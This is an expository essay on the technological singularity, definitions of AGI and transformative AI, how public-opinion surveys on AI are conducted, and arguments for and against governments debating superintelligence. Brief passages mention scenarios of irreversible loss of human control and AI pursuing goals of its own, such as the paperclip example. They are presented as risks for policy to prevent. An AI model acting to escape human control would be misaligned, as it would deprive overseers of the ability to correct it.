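# Public deliberation and public opinion on the technological singularity and transformative AI

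## The singularity, transformative AI and public opinion defined

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which accelerating technology produces greater-than-human intelligence and ordinary forecasting fails. Most versions of the idea centre on artificial intelligence (AI). In these, machines become able to design better machines, and the people who began the process can no longer keep up. Some writers and legislators think governments should debate this prospect at the highest political level. Survey researchers ask the public about it, usually under newer names such as "superintelligence" or "advanced AI". These names do not all mean the same thing, and survey percentages can look more certain than they are, so this section explains the terms and the basic method of polling.

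### The history of the idea

The use of "singularity" in this sense goes back to a friend's memory of the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a tribute published the year after von Neumann's death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. He gave no date for the conversation and did not mention intelligent machines in that sentence.

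In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. This inference also assumes that each gain in design ability outweighs any added difficulty in the next step. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

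Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined von Neumann's term with Good's mechanism in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He forecast that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress would speed up once such an intelligence drove it, including the creation of still greater intelligences on an even shorter timescale. He called the event a singularity because people would have to discard the models they use to predict the future. He noted that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

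Vinge also quoted Good's view that the ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought this missed the disturbing part, since such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good had thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century. That forecast failed, and Vinge acknowledged that his own might too. He reasoned that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of the early 1990s could have as little as one ten-billionth of the brain's computing power. Engineers might then be unable to automate the design work that better hardware requires, so hardware would level off and no runaway would begin.

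These accounts differ enough that critics doubted whether "singularity" meant anything coherent. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from the London think tank Sapience Project, answered that all careful accounts share the features of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is growth at an increasing rate in some quantity, such as computations per dollar, economic output or intelligence itself. Discontinuity is the turning point beyond which nobody can foresee events. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer sees nothing. Superintelligence is intelligence so far above the human level that measures such as IQ become meaningless.

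The marks are most useful for classifying views that have some of them but not all. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because he sees a new kind of intelligence as one more step like the earlier ones on a cosmic scale. Von Neumann's remark, if Vinge read it rightly, includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence, which fits a little awkwardly with Eden's citing it as the canonical definition.

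Eden found that people use "singularity" for two very different events. One is a singularity of machines, in which artificial systems overtake human beings. The other is a singularity of enhanced humans, in which people merge with their technology and overcome disease and ageing. Writers usually describe the first as a threat and the second as a triumph. Vinge had treated both as routes to the same outcome, and suspected that the human route, which he called "intelligence amplification", was the easier one.

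This double meaning is probably one reason why pollsters and officials now rarely say "singularity". *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) uses "advanced AI" in its title and is a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, uses "artificial intelligence" in its questions. The reasons for this wording can only be inferred, but Eden's complaints about "singularity" suggest some. Films have tied the word to robot uprisings, and critics mock the idea as the "rapture of the nerds". A respondent who hears the word might picture the Terminator or eternal youth, and the pollster could not tell which from the answer. An official who uses it risks being mocked before getting to the substance.

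### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Three newer terms are mostly used instead. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition covers any mind, artificial or not, that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest".

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though the exact test is disputed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it from 0 to 100 percent on tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman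 Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing in part that human intelligence is not really general.

Transformative AI is AI defined by its effects: a change to society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term comes from a grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Holden Karnofsky set it out in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He deliberately left aside whether such a system would be conscious or resemble a human mind. Because his basic definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed one with three alternatives, any of which would be enough:

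- AI able to perform all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that drives a transition of that size;
- AI able to do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of the world's wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI-centred technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

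A system that does most office work as well and as cheaply as people do, but makes no scientific discoveries, is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. That definition requires a system to greatly exceed human performance in domains that include science, and this system only matches people at office work. It also would not start Good's intelligence explosion, as long as better AI depends on discoveries the system cannot make.

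Whether the system is AGI depends on the definition. It fails Hassabis's because people do make discoveries. Its lack of discoveries matters less under the definition in *A Definition of AGI*, since most well-educated adults never discover anything either. The system could still fail that definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of test demands parity across the whole range of human abilities, and that the systems researchers examined in 2024 and 2025 were strong on knowledge but weak at storing long-term memories. An office system might work around such a weakness and still fail the test.

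It has a better claim to be transformative. It fails Karnofsky's scientific test, but it passes the economic one if office work earns more than half of the world's wages. That could be true even if most of the world's workers are in fields, shops and factories, because office jobs tend to pay more. If office work accounts for neither most jobs nor most wages, the answer depends on the basic definition and on how large the consequences are. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) write in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that it is far from obvious what a change comparable to the industrial revolution would amount to.

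Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encounter the definition also imagine too small a change, perhaps because they have heard of a "fourth industrial revolution". That phrase usually refers to something much milder. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change after the original industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death and the two world wars.

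These differences matter when interpreting polls. Someone who tells an interviewer that nobody should build superintelligence has not given a view on the office system, even though that system could put them out of work.

### Public opinion and how surveys measure it

Public opinion is the distribution of views on a public question across a population, including the share of people who have no view. Surveys estimate that distribution from the answers of a few hundred or a few thousand people. Respondents usually answer each question in seconds, and some had no view until they were asked. A considered opinion is the view a person holds after receiving balanced information and discussing the question with others. Ordinary polls do not measure considered opinion, so researchers who want to study it have to provide the information and arrange the discussion themselves.

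Quick answers still have some value. Annenberg's researchers asked the same 1,241 American adults some of the same questions in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The August 2026 edition of *Artificial Intelligence* reports the correlation between each person's two answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 that their earlier answers did not help predict their later ones. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the United States over ten years and 0.66 for how often people had used AI in the past month. People's views of a distant future were thus about as stable as their reports of their own recent behaviour, which would not happen if they were guessing at random. This stability does not show that they had thought their answers through, since a person can repeat an unexamined answer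 for years.

People also decline to answer more often when the subject is remote. In the spring wave, Annenberg Public Policy Center researchers found that 10 percent of respondents were "not sure" about AI's effect on medical research, and 30 percent were "not sure" about its effect on relations between the United States and China.

How respondents are recruited for a survey matters as much as what they are told in it. A probability panel is a standing group that researchers recruit by random selection, so that nearly every adult has a known chance of being invited. One example is the American Trends Panel, run by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation in Washington. Faverio, Park and McClain (2026), in *Methodology*, report that 5,119 of the 5,854 panel members sampled in February 2026 responded. This 87 percent response rate covers only people who had already agreed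 to join the panel.

An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered for online surveys, often for small rewards. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at the University of Maryland drew 1,202 adults from several commercial panels of such volunteers. These samples are cheap and quick to collect, but nobody knows how likely any given adult was to be included.

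Both kinds of survey then rely on weighting, which makes some answers count more than others so that the sample resembles the population. If adults under 30 are 20 percent of the population but 10 percent of the sample, each gets a weight of 2. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026), from a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, lists age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote as the characteristics used for weighting. The Program for Public Consultation used a longer list, including income, home ownership and marital status, and its weights ran from 0.13 to 2.36, so one respondent could count about eighteen times as much as another.

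Weighting has a price. When a few people carry a lot of weight, chance differences among those few move the result, and the survey behaves as if it had fewer respondents. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect: the variance of the survey's estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. The margin of error at the usual 95 percent level of confidence is then

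$$\text{margin of error} = 1.96 \times \sqrt{\text{deff} \times \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of respondents, *p* is the share who give a certain answer and deff is the design effect. The figure 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the true value within which 95 percent of samples would fall. Pollsters usually set *p* at 0.5, which gives the widest margin.

Annenberg's spring survey had 1,330 respondents. Without adjustment, its margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.25/1,330), or about ±2.7 percentage points. The design effect of 1.68 multiplies this by √1.68, or about 1.30, which gives the ±3.5 points that the Annenberg Public Policy Center published. The weighted sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of 792 people. The same calculation reproduces the ±5.1-point margin in a survey of users of AI chatbots and similar tools by Elon University's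 Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), which had 500 respondents and a design effect of 1.37.

Not every pollster adjusts the margin of error for weighting. The Future of Life Institute survey's pollster weighted the sample of 2,000 respondents, but the stated margin of ±2.2 points is what the formula gives with a design effect of 1, meaning no adjustment. With Annenberg's design effect, the margin would be ±2.8 points.

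Small groups have much larger margins of error. The spring survey had 115 political independents, for whom the margin is about ±12 points, and 52 percent of them expected AI's impact on the country to be negative. Annenberg published the same wave again in August, with respondents sorted by party a little differently. That version had 162 independents, 42 percent of whom expected a negative impact.

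The margin of error covers only chance in the drawing of the sample. Pew Research Center warns that question wording and practical difficulties can add further error. A sample can also be unrepresentative in a way the weights don't correct, and in surveys about AI the obvious candidate is AI use. In Annenberg's summer wave, 34 percent of adults were heavy users, and 29 percent of those expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 14 percent of light users and 9 percent of non-users. The overall figure was 18 percent. People who sign up to answer questions online may well use AI more than other people do. A sample with 60 percent heavy users, 30 percent light users and 10 percent non-users would have put the overall figure between 22 and 23 percent, an error larger than the published margin. Weighting by age and education would remove only part of that error.

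## The argument that governments should debate the singularity at the highest level

Few people who want governments to debate the singularity set out the whole case in one place. Assembled from several authors, it has five premises:

1. There is a non-negligible probability that AI far more intelligent than people will arrive.
2. Its arrival would affect everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk.
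3. Good policy takes years to make, and nobody could reverse some of the possible outcomes.
4. A few companies now make the decisions that matter most.
5. Only governments acting together can coordinate a response.

The conclusion is that governments should debate the singularity before it arrives, and at a high level: among heads of government and ministers, in national legislatures, or in the main organs of the United Nations. Debating it doesn't commit anyone to a treaty or a ban, or even to believing that the singularity will happen. It does take time from people who have little to spare, and some of the objections are based on that.

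In a 2016 report for policymakers, Eden argued that the subject deserves a hearing. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn worked out what policy should aim for if superintelligence were coming this century. The most direct appeal came in 2025 from a panel of AGI experts convened by the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. The panel, which included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, asked the Assembly to hold a dedicated session on AGI, according to *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), a statement from The Millennium Project, the futures research organisation whose head chaired the panel.

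### Whether the subject deserves a hearing

Eden worried more about people who treated AI risk as unfit for discussion than about people who disagreed about it. He cited an American think tank that had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". He thought such attacks gave the false impression that experts disagreed about whether the subject mattered at all. He argued that society could not risk a "policy vacuum" if the concerns had any truth to them.

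Officials did hear this kind of dismissal. In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for public comments on AI. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reproduces some of the replies. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI assume machines can acquire their own will and consciousness.

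Day's point counters the film version of the idea, but not the version Eden defends. Eden argues that the danger comes from indifference and requires no malice or human-like feelings, just as people building a motorway can destroy an ants' nest without hating the ants. In his main example, which comes from Nick Bostrom, programmers mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips, and it converts the Earth into paperclip factories.

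Eden also argues that the risk of AI is essentially like the risk of any powerful technology, so governments have already dealt with comparable cases. He cites treaties limiting nuclear material and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to hold off on certain genetic experiments and drew up safety guidelines so that other research could continue. Two differences weaken the Asilomar comparison. A study Eden cites found that the dangers discussed in 1975 seemed "overwhelmingly immediate", whereas people placed human-level AI at least fifteen years away. The conference was also mainly a meeting of scientists, which makes it a better precedent for self-regulation than for a debate among heads of government.

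His evidence that experts took the subject seriously is limited too. No participant in the conference sessions he organised in 2009 and 2010 argued that people should ignore AI risk, but researchers who thought the topic silly had little reason to attend. His complaint about tone has better support. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in policy conversations often treat AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at the large technology companies pursue it as a serious goal. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people predict the future of AI, quotes her testimony.

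### The probability of the event

Bostrom and his co-authors assume the first premise without arguing for it, and tell readers who reject it to treat the paper as an intellectual exercise. In a footnote they cite two surveys in which most AI researchers thought human-level machine intelligence would more likely than not exist by 2050 or by 2060. Researchers also put the chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that at 75 percent. The UN panel wrote that many forms of AGI could emerge much sooner, before the end of this decade.

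Fisher and Severini think predictions like these depend on beliefs about history more than on knowledge of the technology. They divide the disputants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and a looser group of sceptics. In their account, the two sides disagree on three questions that no experiment can settle:

- whether intelligence without a biological basis is possible, and whether people would recognise it;
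- how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology;
- whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall.

They reduce the third question to a comparison between bottlenecks and innovations. If new ideas overcome obstacles faster than obstacles appear, each advance makes the next one easier and the world heads for a singularity. If obstacles accumulate faster, it stagnates. Transformationalists point to decades of exponential improvement in computer chips. Sceptics can point to a 2020 economics paper estimating that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Both groups extend trends beyond the data, and the sceptics' trends fail too. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of singularity forecasts, fitted a levelling-off curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to settle at about 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 90 percent.

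Fisher and Severini also question the surveys that Bostrom has relied on. The more recent one had a response rate of 31 percent, and about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who take AGI seriously were probably more likely to attend those conferences and to answer the survey.

This criticism weakens confident forecasts more than it weakens the premise, which requires only a non-negligible probability. Fisher and Severini accept that a case for transformation can be made, especially in its weaker, probabilistic form. But they fault UN Secretary-General António Guterres because in June 2023 he cited scientists' warnings of an existential threat as if all experts agreed, and so skipped the earlier question of whether AGI is coming at all. A high-level debate could easily repeat that mistake. If the dispute is mostly about history and philosophy,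 however, legislators are as entitled to discuss it as engineers are.

Some sceptics deny that recent progress points towards superintelligence. In a commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, described AI as an incremental step in the decades-long expansion of the role of mathematics and data. It argued that credit for AI's famous scientific discoveries belonged to the scientists who had recast old problems in a form the software could handle. That judgement was about the systems of 2023 and doesn't limit what later ones could do. Incremental changes can also add up to a large change if they continue.

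Official expectations of when general AI will arrive can vary widely. The White House's 2016 report, which MIRI's post quotes at length, gave the consensus of private-sector experts as no general AI "for at least decades". It also cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Nine years later, the UN panel was writing about general AI arriving by the end of the decade. Different people made these judgements, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But a government that planned around the 2016 consensus would have allowed far more time than the 2025 panel thought remained.

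### People who never agreed to the risk

The best-known statement of the second premise is Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but would bear her share of the risk if someone built a superintelligence. They infer that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a "Risk Compensation Principle", under which policymakers should consider compensating people in advance for the risk of harm, especially where the harm would kill them and make later compensation impossible.

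The principle does not give the girl any say in the matter, because a company could accept it, promise every person on Earth a payment and carry on without asking anyone. The case for governments debating the risk also depends on the premise that those who impose a risk this large need permission as well as a compensation fund. Her government is the closest thing she has to a representative, though an imperfect one. This may be the best reason to involve the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, instead of a summit of the countries that have AI companies.

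The argument from consent can also count against caution, since the girl in Azerbaijan has not agreed to wait for the benefits of superintelligence either. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a rule which counts an activity's harms to outsiders but not its benefits could produce worse incentives than a rule that ignores both. They list speedy progress among the aims of good policy, partly because superintelligence might bring medical advances in time to save people now alive.

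Some objectors accept that the public has a stake but doubt that it can judge. Fisher and Severini cite several studies in which people without technical training had a poor grasp of how AI works and relied on metaphors and cues from trusted leaders. Legislators may be no better judges. In *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives*, published in Cato Unbound, a libertarian think tank's online journal, the AI researcher Rachel Lomasky recalled that American legislators had questioned Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg without understanding how his company made money. She expected them to legislate on AI like a "bull in a china shop", and thought politicians would exploit people's fear of new technology. In a submission to the White House, Sven Koenig of a computer scientists' association blamed some of that fear on media attention to science fiction and celebrity non-experts.

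These are good reasons to inform a debate properly, but weaker reasons to leave it to specialists. Deciding how much danger to accept from a system is a different task from understanding how it works. Patients, for example, consent to operations they could not perform. Technical knowledge also does not settle the disputed questions. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to disposition, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini therefore want the experts whom governments consult to include far more political theorists and philosophers of history, science and technology.

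Eden thought the issues too important to leave to academics and experts, and he did not want to leave them to pundits either. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had called for public education and democratic control over AI since 2002, predicted in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that ordinary people would be unable to follow the languages of the most intelligent minds and would drop out of the most important policy discussions. If he is right, the public will never be better equipped to debate the subject than it is before such minds exist, which is a reason not to wait. Citizens' assemblies have begun to test how well people judge after receiving balanced information.

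### Too early or too late

For the third premise, the UN panel combined two estimates of time. AGI might arrive within the decade, and national and international systems of governance would take years to set up, so the necessary procedures had to begin at once. Extracts from its report in dw2's *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on the blog of the British futurist David Wood, list six outcomes that action should prevent:

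- irreversible loss of human control over AI systems;
- new weapons of mass destruction, including swarms of autonomous weapons;
- large cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems and other infrastructure;
- extreme concentration of wealth and power, with unemployment and instability;
- existential risks, from misuse or from systems that pursue goals of their own;
- loss of the benefits that well-managed AGI would bring to medicine, education and the fight against poverty.

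The first and fifth of these most directly support the claim about irreversibility. States already negotiate over weapons and infrastructure, where they could recover from some failures.

The panel's urgency is also weaker evidence than it appears. The former Assembly presidents who commissioned the report at a meeting in Seoul in 2024 noted that existing international efforts had concentrated on narrower forms of AI, and specified that the report should stress the urgency of dealing with AGI. Several panel members had publicly warned of extreme risks from AI before they joined. The panel may well be right, but its alarm did not come from an inquiry that was open to either conclusion.

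Bostrom and his co-authors make the same point about time without relying on a forecast. They write that well-considered international norms and institutions typically take "years or decades" to conceive and put in place. During a rapid transition, governments could rush bad rules through or let good rules fall behind events. Debating beforehand should reduce the risk of rushed rules, since legislators would not be considering the subject for the first time in an emergency.

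Lomasky replies that nobody knows enough beforehand. She has some faith that general AI will come one day, but thinks it is so distant that people can hardly foresee what form it will take, let alone how it will affect government. Her example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In 1966 a medical journal published a prediction that such a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Half a century later, she wrote, the equivalent apps were little more than toys. She wanted people to observe how AI affects society before they planned how to control it. She was writing before the current generation of chatbots, so her description of the apps is out of date, but that rather supports her point that people are bad at foreseeing technology.

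Lomasky and the UN panel describe the two halves of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can easily change its course, but people know too little about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, industries, habits and laws have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

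With most technologies, a society that waits to act can still correct its mistakes later, though with difficulty. A city that has built itself around the car can still rebuild, over decades and at great expense. Superintelligence might be worse in two respects. If people lost control of it, they could not correct the mistake later. And if Good was right about an intelligence explosion, there could be very little time between learning what the technology does and losing the chance to change it. Lomasky's advice to observe first depends on having time to act on the observations.

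Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Debate fits this advice because participants can change their minds more easily than they can repeal a law. In Cato Unbound's *A Gradual Way Forward* (2018), Roland Benedikter, a social scientist at Eurac Research in Italy, described a European Parliament discussion of rights for robots in which members seemed to know that the main issues still lay ahead and that it was too early for definitive legislation. The Warnock committee took a similar approach to embryo research in Britain in the 1980s. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* also said that the discussion "may be better had now than later".

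So Lomasky's objection is much stronger against early rules than against early discussion. But discussion has consequences too. Benedikter himself observed that lawmakers who debated rights for robots were already setting precedents, with no experience to guide them.

Barack Obama offered a more relaxed view in 2016. In an interview that MIRI's post quotes, he thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it took three or five decades, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. The White House had asked researchers what such benchmarks might be, and their answers fell into three types:

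- One system handles ever broader and less structured tasks, such as all the routine cleaning of a house.
- Researchers unify methods of AI that had previously worked separately.
- Researchers solve a particular technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to a different one.

A system might pass one of these tests long before the others, and officials could then argue for years about whether the warning had come. Even a clear warning helps only if it gives governments enough time to respond. If the benchmark gives five years' notice of AGI but institutions take ten years to build, they won't be ready when it arrives.

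The most influential objection to early action came from the same White House process. A committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, concluded that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It did not call the concerns baseless, and it favoured research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. But it reasoned that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, and that the best preparation for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems.

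This argument is good to the extent that the two lists of policies overlap, and in 2016 they probably overlapped a lot. Testing software for security flaws is useful however AI develops. But an agreement on how far developers may go towards superintelligence is worth having only if superintelligence is a real prospect, and this kind of policy takes the longest to negotiate. The committee's advice also depended on its forecast. Governments can deal with current problems first and extreme ones later if they have several decades, but they have to choose which to prioritize if AGI might arrive within a few years.

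### Company decisions, distraction and self-interest

In support of the fourth premise, Benedikter cited Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. *Citizen Robot* (Cato Unbound, 2018) recounts how Saudi Arabia made Sophia a citizen in October 2017, partly, Benedikter believed, because of the company's interests and suggestions. Many people dismissed this as a publicity stunt, and Benedikter agreed that Sophia was not AI in the strict sense. But he worried that a firm pursuing profit could set precedents for the whole world without control by a global body or a democratic vote. He wanted states and the UN to officially take up the legal status of robots.

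His subject was robot citizenship, so the example supports the premise only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because a company can also decide to build a much more powerful system without a vote. In his White House submission, by contrast, Hagemann had argued that leading entrepreneurs were ahead of government on the serious questions. He cited OpenAI, then a non-profit, which described itself as free of any need to generate a financial return. OpenAI has since taken on investors and sells its models, so governments cannot rely on that assurance.

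Other critics accept that companies have too much power and think a debate about superintelligence would give them more. James O'Sullivan argues in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that stories about superintelligence draw regulators towards speculative systems. He points to proposals in the United States for obligations on very large models, and to a British taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, whose mandate centres on extreme risks. Ryan Calo, a specialist in robot law who took part in the Cato Unbound exchange, thought the questions that genuine AI might pose were at least a century away. He wanted people to ask instead how the decisions that algorithms already make could erode human rights.

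O'Sullivan's examples show where some political effort has gone, but they don't show that present harms received less attention as a result. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which he acknowledges attempts to regulate present harms as well as future ones. Psychologists can test whether talk of extinction distracts ordinary people from nearer problems, but its effect on legislative time is harder to study because nobody can observe what a parliament would have done otherwise. It is still reasonable to treat distraction as a drawback of the debate, and perhaps the largest one.

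Some people suspect the motives behind the warnings. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen divides the pessimists into naive ideologues and self-interested opportunists. In his view, the opportunists include chief executives who would profit if regulation shielded their firms from start-ups and open-source competitors. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2023), who was hostile to the technology companies, raised a similar suspicion in response to an open letter in which technology leaders and others had expressed alarm about AI. The commentator argued that these leaders feared losing control themselves and wanted governments and corporations to reach an agreement, without public debate, that would keep power where it already was.

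In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), Scott Alexander answered the claim that worry about AI comes from Silicon Valley. He traced the worry to Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and noted that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking had endorsed it before technology tycoons did. The idea's origin does not fully answer Andreessen, because a company can adopt a sincerely held idea for selfish reasons. If the suspicion in the Taipei Times is correct, though, the remedy is an open debate in a legislature, where legislators can challenge company claims and voters can watch.

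Scepticism can also serve commercial interests. From the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer, and fossil-fuel interests later did the same with global warming. They could make regulation seem premature by persuading officials and the public that the science was unsettled, without having to prove their products safe. Companies that expect to profit from very advanced AI would have the same incentive, and the real uncertainty about superintelligence would make doubt easy to sustain.

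AI researchers have had a different reason to play down the subject, because inflated promises had hurt their field before. After a critical review in 1973, Britain's Science Research Council sharply cut its AI funding. In the late 2010s there was little sign of an organised campaign of doubt about superintelligence, and much of the scepticism looked sincere. Interests can lie behind either position, so a motive is a reason for officials to check a claim more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

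### Why governments would have to act together

The fifth premise depends on the incentives of competitors. Bostrom and his co-authors describe a race in which each developer wants to be first to reach superintelligence. To keep up, developers might spend less on safety research, refuse to delay for tests and avoid any method of control that makes a system slower or more expensive to run. A developer that paused to take precautions would mainly help a rival get ahead. A common rule removes that disadvantage, provided it binds every developer that could win.

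Eden reached the same conclusion by asking whether people could control AI. He argued that even a foolproof method would need worldwide enforcement, and that military and commercial incentives would work against it. Totalitarian regimes and corporations might loosen the controls to gain an advantage. He also doubted that a ban would work, because he expected it to push research underground into unmonitored private laboratories.

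The UN panel had four proposals for the special session to consider. The extracts in dw2 describe them as follows:

- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and give member states early warning;
- an international system of best practices and certification for secure and trustworthy AGI;
- a framework convention that sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, with stricter measures for the higher tiers and red lines that developers may not cross;
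- a study of whether to create a UN agency for AGI, for which people have suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

A small group of willing states could start a useful observatory. The convention would do the most to address the race, but it is much more demanding because governments would have to agree on where the red lines are and how to detect a breach.

The word "only" makes the premise stronger than what these authors establish. Besides better global governance, Bostrom and colleagues consider paths on which a single actor gains a decisive advantage and uses it to stabilise the world. Few governments would welcome that unless they expected to be the actor, but it is an alternative to acting together. Governments would also need the companies, which have much of the expertise and carry out the development. An agreement among the few states with leading AI developers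 would do little for the girl in Azerbaijan, but it might slow the race without the rest of the UN.

There are reasons to expect little from a debate among all states at the UN. Benedikter predicted that states such as China and Saudi Arabia would break ethical limits to gain technological advantages, and he saw the UN's silence about Sophia as a sign of a deep crisis in the organisation. Wood urged his readers to press their foreign ministries for a session, but he also doubted that the General Assembly would ever pay the subject enough attention. These doubts are a reason not to hold a debate only if it would take substantial resources or do harm.

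Fisher and Severini explain how such a debate might do harm. States and companies that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong incentive to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A president who tells the world that superintelligence is near and will decide the balance of power could start the race that the debate was meant to prevent.

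### An illustrative calculation

Hagemann argued that officials should not speak of AI in alarming terms while nobody could quantify the risk. One response is to ask how large the numbers would have to be for a debate to be worthwhile. The figures below are invented for illustration and are not estimates. Ignoring any effect on a race, a debate is worth holding if

$$p \times r \times L > C$$

where *p* is the probability that superintelligence arrives, *r* is the amount by which the debate reduces the chance of disaster if it does, *L* is the loss in a disaster and *C* is the cost of the debate.

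Suppose that *p* is 10 percent and that the debate lowers the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, so *r* is 0.001. Let *L* be one year of world output, $81 trillion in the 2017 estimate that Bostrom and his co-authors cite. That figure is far too low for the loss from human extinction, but it keeps the example from depending on astronomical stakes. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.001 × $81 trillion, or $8.1 billion. If a special session and its preparation cost $50 million, the benefit is 162 times the cost. The debate would break even if it lowered the chance of disaster by about six in a million.

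*C* should include the value of whatever else the officials would have done, so it can account for critics' worry that the debate would be a distraction. With the same figures, the debate stops being worthwhile if the work it displaces on present harms is worth more than about $8 billion.

Now let *q* be the probability that official attention speeds up a race, and *s* the amount by which a faster race raises the chance of disaster if superintelligence arrives. The condition becomes

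$$p \times (r - q \times s) \times L > C$$

Suppose a faster race would raise the chance of disaster by one percentage point, so *s* is 0.01. The expected value of the debate then depends on *q* as follows:

| Probability that the debate speeds up a race | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | $8.05 billion |
| 5 percent | $4.00 billion |
| 10 percent | –$0.05 billion |
| 20 percent | –$8.15 billion |

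The sign flips just below 10 percent. Beyond that point, raising the stakes does not make the debate worthwhile, because *p* and *L* multiply the harm as much as the benefit. Once the cost is small by comparison, the sign depends almost entirely on whether *r* is larger than *q* × *s*. Advocates who cite the size of the catastrophe have therefore shown that the debate matters, but not that it would help.

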